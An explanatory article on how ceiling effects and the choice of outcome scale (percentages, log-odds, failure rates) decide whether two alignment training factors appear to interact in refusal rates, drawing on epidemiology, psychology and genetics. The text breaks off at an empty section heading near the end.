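# How ceiling effects and the choice of outcome scale affect whether alignment training factors appear to interact

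## What it means for two training factors to interact

Alignment training is the part of building a language model that aims to make it behave as its developers want. For example, the model should refuse to help someone poison a neighbour but still answer a student's question about toxicology. Developers usually combine several measures, such as removing some documents from the model's training text, adding others, showing the model examples of good answers, and rewarding it for answers that people prefer. Each measure is a training factor, a feature of training that can be present or absent. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

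To find out whether factors A and B interact, a researcher trains four models that are otherwise alike: one with neither factor, one with A only, one with B only and one with both. She gives all four the same harmful prompts and counts refusals. The same four counts can make each factor appear to weaken, not change or strengthen the other's effect, depending only on whether she expresses the results as percentages, odds or failure rates.

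### Where the factors enter training

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. This stage is called pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. They then trained the models on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents, a shorter stage called midtraining. At this point a model continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning changes that by training the model to imitate written conversations. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations, about 150,000 of which dealt with safety. The last stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better, and makes the model more likely to give the better answer and less likely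 to give the worse one. They used 270,000 pairs, 26,000 of them on safety.

A factor can apply at any of these stages. One of the team's factors filtered the pretraining data. A blocklist flagged 9.3% of the data for discussing AI systems, and the team replaced the flagged documents with repeats from the remaining text so that filtering did not also shrink the dataset. Another factor added synthetic documents, roughly 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The team also trained a model with both changes, completing the set of four. Each run took about 20,000 H100 hours, so the fourth model required substantial additional compute.

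To study an interaction between two training factors, a researcher has to set both herself. Suppose she applies preference training to two existing base models, one of which was trained on filtered data. She has intervened on preference training but only observed data filtering, so a difference in the results could come from anything else that differs between the base models. In *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, Knol and VanderWeele (2012) use "interaction" only when the question is about the effect of intervening on both factors. When it is about the effect of intervening on just one, they use "effect modification".

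### What the scores count

The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model declines to answer. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts for which it gives the requested help. For a harmlessness rating, a person or a second model scores each response, say from 1 to 5, and the researcher averages the scores.

These measures can give different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, reports a "harmless response rate", the share of harmful prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm. In one test, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then explained in detail how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's deliberately strict grading flagged many responses of this kind, even though the model had refused the explicit request. A model that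 refused everything would get a perfect score, so Anthropic also reports over-refusal, the share of benign prompts that a model refuses.

The arithmetic is simplest if every response to a harmful prompt counts as either a refusal or a failure. The refusal rate is p00 for the model trained with neither factor, p10 for A only, p01 for B only and p11 for both. The corresponding failure rates, f00, f10, f01 and f11, are one minus these refusal rates.

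### Why anyone would want to know

Two extreme cases show why interactions matter. In the first, the model with neither factor refuses nothing and the other three refuse everything. Either factor is enough, so losing one does not change the refusal rate as long as the other remains. In the second, the model with both factors refuses everything and the other three refuse nothing, so losing either factor lowers refusals from 100% to zero.

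Training factors are sometimes lost, as when a developer drops a filter because it costs too much, or a user fine-tunes an openly released model and erodes its preference training. Real results fall somewhere between the two cases, and anyone deciding how much care to give each factor needs to know which case the results are closer to.

### One set of results on three scales

The usual measure of interaction compares the joint effect of the factors with the sum of their separate effects. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, written for epidemiologists, start from the expression

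(p11 − p00) − [(p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00)]

which simplifies to

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

The interaction equals the effect of A when B is present, p11 − p01, minus the effect of A alone, p10 − p00. A positive value means that A has a larger effect when B is present, and a negative value means that it has a smaller one. The value is −1 when either factor suffices and +1 when both are needed.

This formula doesn't have to use plain percentages. *Interpretation of Interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) describes interaction in general as a failure of separate effects to add up, and for yes/no outcomes it allows the effects to be added on some function of the probability. Choosing that function means choosing the outcome scale. Two alternatives to percentage points matter most for refusals.

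The log-odds of a rate p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). A refusal rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, because refusals and failures to refuse are equally common. Each one-unit increase in log-odds multiplies the odds of refusal by about 2.7, and the scale has no upper or lower limit.

The log failure rate is the natural logarithm of f. Adding on this scale is the same as multiplying failure rates, so two factors are additive here if each divides the failure rate by the same number whether or not the other is present.

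Now take four models that refuse 50%, 88.1%, 88.1% and 98.2% of harmful prompts. The bottom row applies the interaction formula to each column.

| Model | Refusal rate | Failure rate | Log-odds of refusal | Log failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | −0.69 |
| A only | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 | −2.13 |
| B only | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 | −2.13 |
| Both | 98.2% | 1.8% | 4 | −4.02 |
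| Interaction | −28.0 points | +28.0 points | 0 | −0.46 |

A adds 38.1 percentage points alone and 10.1 when added to B, so the factors seem to interfere with each other, and a reader might conclude that they are largely redundant. In log-odds, A adds 2 in both cases, so there is no interaction. In failure rates, A cuts failures 4.2-fold alone (from 50% to 11.9%) and 6.6-fold when added to B (from 11.9% to 1.8%). If A cut failures 4.2-fold in both cases, the model with both factors would fail on 2.8% of prompts. It fails on fewer, so the factors seem to reinforce each other.

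All three descriptions are correct. A removes 76% of the failures alone and 85% when combined with B, but with B there are far fewer failures to remove, so the larger share amounts to fewer points.

This is an old problem in epidemiology. VanderWeele and Knol give an example in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 0.67% with asbestos only, 0.95% with smoking only and 4.5% with both. The interaction is positive in percentage points, at almost 3 points. It is negative on the ratio scale, because the joint risk is 0.78 times what it would be if the two relative risks multiplied.

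If two factors each have an effect on their own, they must interact on the percentage-point scale, the ratio scale, or both. If their effects add in percentage points, then p11 = p10 + p01 − p00. If they also multiply as ratios, then p11 × p00 = p10 × p01. Substituting the first equation into the second gives (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) = 0, which holds only if at least one factor has no effect on its own. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it rather uninteresting to say only that some interaction exists.

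The decision a researcher faces can determine which scale she needs. Out of 1,000 harmful prompts, A prevents 381 failures in a model without B and 101 in a model with it. Someone who can apply A to only one of the two models, and who cares about the number of harmful answers, should apply it to the model without B. This is easy to see in percentage points. Someone asking what happens if the fully trained model loses A may care more that failures would rise 6.6-fold. An interaction is removable if it vanishes on some scale, but Berrington de González and Cox caution that people must still be able to interpret that scale.

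In practice, researchers often choose the scale out of habit. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% assessed interaction in some form and only one reported it on the additive scale. They attribute the preference for ratios to convenience, because standard software for logistic regression (a model that is linear in log-odds) prints them automatically. They recommend reporting both kinds of measure, which seems right for alignment experiments too, since both can be calculated from the same four rates.

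### Near the ceiling and near the floor

In the worked example, the interaction in percentage points had to be negative whatever the fourth model's refusal rate was. For the effects of A and B to add up, that model, which has both factors, would have to refuse 88.1 + 88.1 − 50 = 126.2% of the prompts. Even a perfect score of 100% would have left an interaction of −26.2 points. A negative result of this kind reflects the upper limit of the percentage scale and provides very little information about the factors.

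A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so near the maximum that they cannot show further improvement. The model with both factors is already close to the maximum. Adding a third factor, also worth 2 units of log-odds, raises its refusal rate from 98.2% to 99.75%. This is a gain of less than 2 percentage points, whereas the same increase in log-odds added 38 points to the model with neither factor. On a test of 200 prompts, the expected number of failures falls from between three and four to about 0.5, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

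A floor effect is the equivalent of a ceiling effect at the bottom of the scale. Suppose the researcher keeps A and B but switches to much more persuasive prompts, so that the model with neither factor refuses only 1.8% of them. If each factor still adds 2 to the log-odds of refusal, the models with one factor refuse 11.9% and the model with both refuses 50%. A now adds 10.1 percentage points alone and 38.1 when B is also present. The interaction is therefore +28.0 percentage points, the same size as before but with the opposite sign, even though only the prompts have changed.

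Published safety scores tend to be near the top of the scale. In Anthropic's September 2026 figures, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of single harmful requests without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives a model before the user writes anything) and to 99.53% with the claude.ai system prompt. On single requests concerning child safety, three earlier models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, all scored 100% without a system prompt, so that test cannot be used to rank them or detect an improvement in any of them. In longer conversations about child safety, where a simulated user works towards the harmful request over several turns, the three behaved appropriately 86%, 88% and 89% of the time. The margins of error there are 4 to 5 points, so these scores cannot be used to rank the models either, but a better model could still score higher.

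When scores are close to 100%, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference in the failure rate. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic called this improvement of about 1.5 percentage points slight, but the failure rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

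The same holds with two influences. In the 2026 figures, the system prompt on claude.ai was associated with a gain of 2.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5 (from 96.67% to 99.20%) and 2.6 points for Claude Fable 5 (from 96.94% to 99.54%). These gains are nearly equal, but failures fell 4.2-fold for Sonnet 5 and 6.7-fold for Fable 5. Neither the prompt nor the choice of model is a training factor, and the two models differ in many ways, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic. Log-odds would give almost the same result as failure rates here, because when nearly every response is a refusal, p is close to 1 and the odds p/(1 − p) are close to 1/f. The two scales differed in the worked example because it started from 50%.

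### Three claims under one word

Someone who reports that two training factors interact may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The most modest claim is that, on a stated scale, the two factors' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Apart from sampling error, this is a matter of calculation from the four rates. Berrington de González and Cox find the word "interaction" unfortunate because it suggests that the factors act on each other, which the calculation does not imply.

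A stronger claim is that the factors interact on a latent scale, an unobserved quantity assumed to produce the scores. For example, each model may have some tendency to refuse, and each prompt may add a random push towards or away from refusal, with the model refusing whenever the sum passes a threshold. An interaction then means that A shifts the tendency by a different amount when B is present. Log-odds are the right scale for testing this if the pushes follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and on that assumption the worked example contains no interaction. The normal distribution is also bell-shaped and just as natural an assumption. With normal pushes, two additive factors that each raise refusals from 50% to 88.1% would together produce 99.1%, so the observed 98.2% falls short and the latent interaction is negative. The researcher cannot determine from the four rates alone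 which distribution is right.

Two factors are jointly necessary for a prompt if only the model trained with both handles it safely. This claim about particular prompts bears most directly on what happens when a factor is lost. VanderWeele and Knol clearly distinguish joint necessity from statistical interaction, and the worked example shows why. The model with only A fails on 119 of 1,000 prompts, and so does the model with only B. If these are the same 119 prompts, the factors are jointly necessary for most of them. If the two sets do not overlap, no prompt required both factors. The refusal rates are the same in either case.

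## Mathematical results: which interactions a change of scale can remove

In the worked example, the two factors interact in percentage points but not in log-odds. Other sets of four rates show an interaction on every scale that keeps the rates in the same order, so a researcher who finds one can rule out the choice of scale as the explanation. The rule for recognising these sets comes from measurement theory. Psychologists adopted it because they had to decide what they could infer about memory from the percentage of correct answers.

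### What a response rate stands for

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagines an experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds, under one of two conditions. They do better in the first condition at both delays, and the gap is wider after 20 seconds. The wider gap does not necessarily mean that people forget faster in the second condition.

Loftus objects that a recall rate is interesting only as a reflection of something unobserved, such as the quality of the information in memory. Usually a researcher knows only that better information leads to more correct answers, not how many more. Loftus draws four curves that could relate quality to recall. All four rise throughout, so the same condition has the better information at each delay whichever curve is used, but the comparison of forgetting rates depends on the curve. On two of the curves, quality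 declines faster in the second condition. On the third it declines equally fast in both, and on the fourth it declines faster in the first.

He calls an interaction uninterpretable if it is open to this kind of doubt. When a researcher trusts only the order of the scores, most interactions are uninterpretable, and so is the absence of an interaction if both factors have an effect. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example. On a 100 km trip, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, but the same 10 km/h increase from 60 to 70 km/h saves only about 14.

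If the curve flattens as it rises, equal steps on the latent scale produce smaller and smaller gains in the observed rate. Suppose that two factors both raise refusals and that the curve only flattens over the range containing all four rates. A positive interaction in percentage points must then also be positive on the latent scale, whereas a negative one may be due to the flattening alone. An S-shaped curve steepens before it flattens, so this guarantee does not cover its whole range. For log-odds, the curve flattens above 50%, so the guarantee applies when all four rates are above 50%.

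Loftus's premise only partly fits alignment research, because developers care how many harmful answers a model gives, whereas few people care how many words a volunteer recalls. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt claims about interactions on the latent scale, but they don't object to interactions claimed only for the observed data, such as a count of harmful answers.

### The rule for four models

Let g be a function that gives each refusal rate a score. It is strictly increasing, which means that a higher rate always gets a higher score. The interaction disappears on this scale if

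g(p11) + g(p00) = g(p10) + g(p01).

Suppose first that each factor changes the refusal rate both with and without the other. Then a function g that satisfies the equation exists exactly when neither factor raises the rate in one case and lowers it in the other.

If the effect of A or B reverses depending on whether the other is present, no change of scale can remove the interaction. If A raises refusals without B and lowers them with B, then p10 > p00 and p11 < p01. Because g preserves order, g(p10) > g(p00) and g(p11) < g(p01). Adding these inequalities gives g(p11) + g(p00) < g(p10) + g(p01), so the interaction is negative on every scale. If A does the opposite, the interaction is positive on every scale. The same argument works for B.

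If neither factor reverses direction and both raise refusals, then p00 is the lowest of the four rates, p11 is the highest, and the other two lie between them. We can score the lowest rate 0, the highest 3, and the middle two 1 and 2 in ascending order, or 1.5 each if they are equal. Both sides of the equation then equal 3. Joining the (rate, score) points with straight lines, and extending the lines beyond the end points, gives a strictly increasing function that removes the interaction. If a factor lowers refusals instead, swapping its "present" and "absent" labels only exchanges the two sides of the equation, so the proof still holds.

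That leaves tables in which a factor has no effect somewhere. If A has no effect with or without B, then p10 = p00 and p11 = p01, so the equation holds for any g and there is no interaction on any scale. If A has an effect without B but none with it, then p11 = p01 and the equation reduces to g(p00) = g(p10), which is impossible because p00 and p10 differ. No strictly increasing function can remove this interaction, even though neither factor reverses direction.

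The three columns below differ only in the refusal rate of the model with both factors.

| | Removable | Borderline | Order reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither factor | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A only | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| B only | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Both | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Effect of A without B | +25 points | +25 points | +25 points |
| Effect of A with B | +10 points | 0 points | −10 points |
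| Interaction | −15 points | −25 points | −35 points |

In the first column, replacing 20%, 45%, 60% and 70% with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 removes the interaction, because A then adds one unit with or without B. Each percentage point between 60% and 70% now adds 2.5 times as much to the score as one between 20% and 45%. Raising the score for 70% to 4 makes the interaction positive.

None of the usual scales would have shown that this interaction is removable. On its own, A adds 1.19 to the log-odds and removes 31% of the failures. With B, it adds 0.44 and removes 25%. A looks weaker with B on all three scales. Trying several plausible scales, as Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend, makes a conclusion more credible, but an interaction that appears on all of them may still be removable.

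Developers choose training factors that they expect to raise refusals of harmful prompts. If both factors do so, alone and in combination, then under this rule a change of scale can always remove the interaction, however large it is and however many prompts the researcher uses. Only a factor that lowers refusals in some condition can produce an order reversal. This has happened in trained language models, as a later section describes.

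### Ties at 100%

Loftus counted the cases in the middle column of the table as interpretable. Wagenmakers and colleagues classed them separately, as "borderline nonremovable", because they are nonremovable only if one effect is exactly zero. A nonsignificant test result does not establish that the effect is zero. They warn in particular against relying on a condition so easy or so hard that small differences could not show up in it.

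A benchmark of harmful prompts can easily produce a tie. Suppose the model with neither factor refuses 60% of the prompts, the model with only A refuses 90%, and the other two both refuse 100%. A adds 30 points without B and nothing with B. By the rule, no strictly increasing function can remove this interaction, though that result depends on the tie at 100%.

But a scale that cuts off high values can create such an interaction. Suppose a model's latent safety score starts at 60, and A adds 30 and B adds 50. The scores are 60 with neither, 90 with A, 110 with B and 140 with both, so there is no interaction. If the benchmark reports every score above 100 as 100, these become 60, 90, 100 and 100. The proof does not cover this case because the cut-off is not strictly increasing, as it maps both 110 and 140 to 100. Loftus acknowledges this gap in a note, where he says his arguments assume that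 none of the probabilities being estimated is exactly 0 or 1.

Testing on a limited number of prompts has a similar effect, even if the scale has no hard cut-off. Suppose that A multiplies the odds of refusal by 6 in every case, which raises the rate from 60% to 90% without B. If the model with only B refuses 99.5% of prompts, the model with both refuses 99.92%. On a test of 200 prompts, assuming that failures are independent, there is about a 31% chance that neither model fails even once. Both would then score 100%, and the results would show an interaction that no change of scale could remove, even though the factors do not interact in log-odds.

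A tie at 100% is therefore much weaker evidence than an order reversal. If the model with both factors refuses clearly less often than the model with B only, a ceiling cannot be the cause.

### How researchers read interactions

Wagenmakers and colleagues tested whether psychologists understood this three decades after Loftus's article. They showed 100 people, mostly graduate students and faculty, three graphs of invented results: one with an order reversal, one with a borderline interaction and one with a removable interaction. Each graph came with a claim about an underlying process, for example that a longer delay affects the long-term memory of young adults more than that of older adults. About half of the participants agreed with the claim based on the removable interaction, and only four correctly explained why it did not follow.

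Researchers probably had not learned from their textbooks that a change of scale can remove some interactions. Wagenmakers and colleagues checked 14 popular introductions to statistics, and none mentioned it. Of 12 more advanced books, three discussed it briefly. The team also classified all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. Four were non-removable, 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. In many cases the team had to judge by eye because the articles did not report the necessary tests.

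The problem extends beyond interactions. The analysis of variance, the standard way of analysing a two-by-two experiment, divides the results into three effects: the average effect of A, the average effect of B, and the interaction. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, conclude that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable.

The same rule can be stated in terms of the interaction's size. Let x be the effect of A without B and y its effect with B. The average effect of A is (x + y)/2, and the analysis of variance measures the interaction, with the same divisor, as (y − x)/2. Since (x + y)² − (y − x)² = 4xy, the interaction is smaller in size than the average effect exactly when x and y have the same sign, meaning that A does not reverse direction. The same holds for B. A change of scale can therefore remove an interaction that is smaller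 in size than both average effects, but not one that is larger than at least one of them.

When the interaction isn't the smallest effect, one of the average effects is, and a change of scale can remove that instead. In the order-reversal column, A raises refusals by 25 points without B and lowers them by 10 with B, an average gain of 7.5 points. If the rates 20%, 45%, 50% and 60% are scored as 0, 1, 2 and 3, these changes become a gain of one unit and a loss of one unit, which average to zero. No order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction in this case, but whether A raises refusals on average depends on the scale.

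Garcia-Marques and colleagues also note that a removable interaction need not come from faulty measurement. They imagine runners preparing for a 5 km race, for whom early registration adds two training runs a week and a running partner adds one. These effects on the number of runs are additive, but extra training has diminishing returns, so a partner takes 5 minutes off the time of someone who registers late and only 1 minute off the time of someone who registers early. The times are measured correctly, and the interaction arises because training affects speed nonlinearly. Similarly, two training factors might have additive effects on how strongly a language model recognises a request as harmful, while refusal depends nonlinearly on recognition. The interaction in refusals would then be real, but it would be wrong to infer that one factor had changed how the other influences recognition.

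They advise designing experiments so that the interaction is large and at least one of the average effects is small. A laboratory psychologist can do this by adjusting the difficulty of the materials until an unwanted average effect disappears. The advice is harder to follow for someone who chose both training factors because they work.

### One scale for more than four rates

If four rates are in the right order, a researcher can always find a scale that removes the interaction, because she can freely choose the score each rate gets. More data limit her choice, since the same function has to work for all the data.

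Testing the same four models on a second set of prompts can be enough to reveal an interaction that no change of scale removes. Suppose that on both sets the model with neither factor refuses 50% of prompts and each model with one factor refuses 70%, but the model with both refuses 80% on the first set and 90% on the second. For either set alone, there is a scale on which the factors don't interact. On the first set, that scale must make the step from 70% to 80% equal to the step from 50% to 70%. On the second, it must make the step from 70% to 90% equal to the step from 50% to 70%. No scale can do both, because 80% and 90% would then have the same score. If one scale applies to both sets, the factors interact on at least one of them.

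This test requires no further training, but it assumes that all prompts relate to a model's tendency to refuse in the same way. That may not be true of prompts about weapons and prompts about self-harm. Item response theory, covered in a later section, makes a related assumption when it places all prompts on one latent scale.

The alternative is to give each factor more than two levels. Conjoint measurement, a theory Luce and Tukey introduced in 1964, specifies which patterns of ranks are compatible with additive effects. Loftus illustrates it with two invented three-by-three tables. Here is the first, with his factors relabelled as data filtering and preference training. The numbers after the percentages are scores on a scale that removes the interaction.

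| Preference training | No filtering | Light filtering | Heavy filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% (0) | 35% (2) | 40% (3) |
| Half | 45% (4) | 50% (6) | 65% (7) |
| Full | 50% (6) | 70% (8) | 90% (9) |

On the new scale, light filtering adds 2 and heavy filtering adds 3, whatever the amount of preference training. Loftus's second table differs in only one number, with heavy filtering without preference training giving 55% instead of 40%. More of either factor still raises refusals everywhere, so a change of scale can remove the interaction from any two-by-two table taken from the larger one. However, no change of scale can remove the interaction from the whole table.

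The proof combines two comparisons. First, full preference training with light filtering (70%) beats half preference training with heavy filtering (65%). If effects add on some scale, going from half to full preference training must raise the outcome more on that scale than going from light to heavy filtering. Second, half preference training alone (45%) beats light filtering alone (35%), so the first half of preference training must raise the outcome more than light filtering does. Together, these inequalities imply that full preference training alone must beat heavy filtering alone. It does in the first table, by 50% to 40%, but in the second it loses by 50% to 55%, so no additive scale exists for the second table. This condition is called double cancellation because the terms for half preference training and light filtering cancel when one adds the two inequalities.

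The test needs nine trained models instead of four, which is a serious obstacle when each pretraining run costs as much as those of Tice and colleagues. It also depends on the order of rates that may be close together. With 200 prompts per model and independent errors, the standard error of the difference between rates of 50% and 55% is about 5 points, so chance could easily have reversed the decisive comparison.

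Conjoint measurement also permits strange scales. Any scale that removes the interaction in the first table must treat the 5 points between 45% and 50% as equal to the 25 points between 10% and 35%. Few people would accept such a scale as a natural measure of safety, and Berrington de González and Cox would presumably prefer to keep the interaction.

Tukey's one-degree-of-freedom test checks only for a simple bend in the scale. It starts from an additive model, in which each cell of the table is an overall mean plus a row effect a and a column effect b. It then adds one term, λab, and tests whether λ differs from zero. The test uses the product ab because, when additive effects pass through a gently curved scale, the largest term in the resulting interaction is proportional to ab. λ is negative if the curve flattens and positive if it steepens. Berrington de González and Cox suggest that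 a product of this type may be the better way to test for interaction between two quantitative factors.

A three-by-three table can depart from additivity in four independent ways, known as degrees of freedom. Tukey's term uses one, leaving three to show whether any interaction remains that a simple bend does not explain. In the first of Loftus's tables, the term accounts for only about 7% of the interaction sum of squares, which confirms that the scale required to remove the interaction is far from a simple bend. A two-by-two table has only one degree of freedom for interaction, so Tukey's term always fits perfectly and the test cannot show whether a simple bend explains the interaction.

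### One curve for many mutations

Geneticists have applied these ideas to data with far more than nine cells. They use the term epistasis when the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present, and whether mutations appear to interact in this way can depend on the scale of measurement. *Physical constraints on epistasis* (2019) describes a typical case. The effects of mutations on a protein's folding energy may add up, but stability is a curved function of that energy, so the mutations appear to interact strongly when a researcher measures stability.

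Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, tried to separate interactions between mutations from the effects of a curved scale. They first simulated five mutations with purely additive effects and passed the results through a curve that flattened towards the top. An ordinary analysis found interactions among as many as four mutations, although the simulation included none.

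To correct for the scale, Sailer and Harms plot the observed outcome for each combination of mutations against the sum of those mutations' average effects. The points follow a curve if the scale is curved, and combinations lie off that curve if their particular mutations interact. Sailer and Harms fit one simple curve to all the points, use it to straighten the scale, and look for interactions in the remaining deviations. In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, the estimates matched the true values well after straightening (R² = 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly without it (R² = 0.24).

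They then applied the method to seven published datasets, each covering every combination of five or six genetic changes. The scale was noticeably curved in five of them. The most striking change was in a dataset on antibiotic resistance in bacteria, where two large interactions between pairs of mutations shrank almost to zero and 6 of the 27 interaction terms changed sign. The original study had considered those two interactions important for the course of evolution, but they probably came from the way its researchers constructed the outcome scale. The researchers had ranked the bacteria by resistance and assigned them fitness values from an exponential distribution, and the fitted curve recovered that distribution.

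But much of the apparent interaction remained. All seven datasets still contained statistically significant interactions among three or more mutations, which accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation in the outcome, averaging 12.7%. Sailer and Harms had expected to explain away more of the interaction. They caution that the seven datasets may not be typical, since the original researchers chose to measure and publish them because they were interesting.

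Otwinowski, McCandlish and Plotkin also fitted a single curve over additive mutation effects in 2018. According to *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple* (Dupic, Phillips and Desai, 2024), this approach is now widespread in research on protein evolution, and studies that use it typically report fewer significant interactions.

### When the curve absorbs too much

Dupic and his co-authors think that a model with fewer interactions is not always better. They simulated 12 mutations with additive effects and four interactions between specific pairs, but built no curve into the simulation. When they plotted the results against the predictions of an additive model, the points still followed a visible curve. A researcher could easily have mistaken this curve for a limit of the measuring instrument and straightened it, which would have hidden the four real interactions and made the estimates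 of the additive effects less accurate.

Theoretical work by Reddy and Desai (2021), *Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait*, also shows that widespread interactions between individual mutations can themselves produce a smooth pattern of diminishing returns. Conversely, *Functional bottlenecks can emerge from non-epistatic underlying traits* (2025) explains that any curve over an additive trait can be rewritten as a sum, possibly infinite, of interactions among many mutations. In practice the two descriptions may fit about equally well, as they did for the antibody variants in *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability*.

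Dupic and colleagues say that a curve can always capture specific interactions, but this is true only if the curve can fall as well as rise. A curve that always rises cannot remove an order reversal or a failure of double cancellation. Within those limits the objection is sound, and a good fit does not show that the curve is real.

Sailer and Harms anticipate part of this, acknowledging that a more complicated curve moves more variation from "interaction" to "scale", and that a sufficiently complicated one would absorb all of it. They recommend using standard statistical criteria to choose the simplest curve that captures most of the variation without fitting noise. Their own curve has three adjustable parameters, whereas a full description of the interactions among six mutations has dozens. *MoCHI*, a neural-network tool for such data, fits the curve and the specific interactions at the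 same time, so that variation isn't automatically attributed to one before the other. Its developers report that it separated the two correctly in two datasets, one with 3,072 variants of a human gene segment.

Simplicity alone cannot decide the question, because a few real interactions can imitate a simple curve. It is better to look for evidence about the curve that does not come from the fit. Dupic and colleagues recommend measuring the curve directly where possible. Otherwise, they would ask whether there is reason to expect the outcome to be additive, whether all values lie within the instrument's range, whether a specific interaction could have produced the curve, and whether straightening it makes the description much simpler. They kept the original scale for their own antibody data. The outcome was a binding energy, which they expected to be additive, and straightening the scale barely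 simplified the model. In several cases, the clusters of extreme values that looked like a floor or ceiling came from particular mutations.

Alignment researchers have no quantity like binding energy that theory leads them to expect will be additive. They can check whether refusal rates are too close to 100%, but they cannot use a single table of four rates to compare a curved scale with an interaction as explanations. Whenever neither factor's effect reverses direction, some curve fits all four rates exactly without an interaction. Genetic studies could make the comparison because a single curve had to fit at least 32 combinations.

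## Causal theory: when rates show that both factors are needed

Four refusal rates can sometimes show that some prompts need both factors, even when the rates cannot rule out a curved scale. The model trained with both A and B refuses such a prompt, but neither of the models trained with only one factor does. Whether a prompt needs both factors does not depend on the scale used for the rates, such as percentages or log-odds.

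The theory comes from epidemiology, where researchers ask whether some people fall ill only when two hazards act together. Applying it to prompts and training factors is an inference, and every example with refusal rates in this section depends on that inference.

### Sufficient causes

In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed describing a disease by the combinations of conditions that bring it about, which he called sufficient causes. The disease occurs whenever all the components of a sufficient cause are present, and no component is superfluous. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* repeats Rothman's example of cholera. Drinking contaminated water causes cholera only when other factors are also present. But if drinking contaminated water is a component of every sufficient cause of cholera, nobody can get the disease without drinking it.

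Refusals can also have several sufficient causes. Preference training alone might be enough to make a model refuse a request that names a weapon outright, while refusing a request disguised as fiction might require both preference training and filtered data.

Researchers cannot observe sufficient causes directly. At most, data could reveal an individual's response pattern, which is the outcome under each of the four combinations of A and B. With two possible outcomes per combination, there are 16 patterns. *Unraveling Causality* explains that each person has exactly one pattern but may be at risk from several sufficient causes, or from none. Different sets of sufficient causes can therefore produce the same pattern.

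VanderWeele and Richardson (2012), in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, show that if an individual has the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone, every possible set of sufficient causes includes one that contains both A and B. They call this a sufficient-cause interaction.

### The basic test

Suppose no prompt needs both factors. Then whenever the model with both factors refuses a prompt, at least one of the single-factor models refuses it too. The share of prompts that at least one single-factor model refuses is at most p10 + p01, because that sum counts each of these prompts once or twice. So p11 can exceed p10 + p01 only if some prompts need both factors.

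The size of the excess is informative too. The single-factor models account for at most p10 + p01 of the refusals, so at least

p11 − p10 − p01

of all prompts must need both factors. Earlier tests assumed that neither factor ever prevents the outcome. Tyler VanderWeele and James Robins showed in 2008 how to do without that assumption.

The model with neither factor may also refuse some of the prompts in this count, though it would be odd for each factor alone to break a refusal and the two together to restore it. Strict joint necessity requires that only the model with both factors refuses. The researcher therefore also subtracts p00, which gives a lower bound of p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 on the share of prompts that meet this condition.

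### Factors that never cause a failure

If a developer assumes that neither factor ever turns a refusal into a harmful answer, only six of the 16 patterns are possible. The last column shows what a prompt with each pattern adds to the interaction in percentage points, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

| Models that refuse the prompt | Contribution to the interaction |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Only the model with both factors (joint necessity) | +1 |
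| The two models with A | 0 |
| The two models with B | 0 |
| All except the model with neither factor (redundancy) | −1 |
| All four | 0 |

Under this assumption, the interaction in percentage points equals the share of prompts that need both factors minus the share of redundant ones. Any positive interaction therefore shows that some prompts need both factors, which makes the test much easier to pass. An interaction of zero may mean that there are no prompts of either kind or equal numbers of each.

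*Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* gives this condition for two treatments that help patients survive, which are closely analogous to training factors that help a model refuse. The condition requires that neither treatment harms any patient.

VanderWeele and Richardson call this a strong assumption because it has to hold for every individual, not just on average. Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, the model with neither factor refuses prompts 1 to 20, and that B alone changes nothing. A alone removes the refusals on prompts 1 to 10 but adds refusals on prompts 21 to 30. The model with both factors refuses prompts 1 to 30. The refusal rate is 20% with neither factor, 20% with either one alone and 30% with both, so the interaction is +10 points, yet no prompt needs both factors to be refused. The interaction comes from prompts 1 to 10,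 where A removes the refusals unless B is also present.

### Joint necessity without a log-odds interaction

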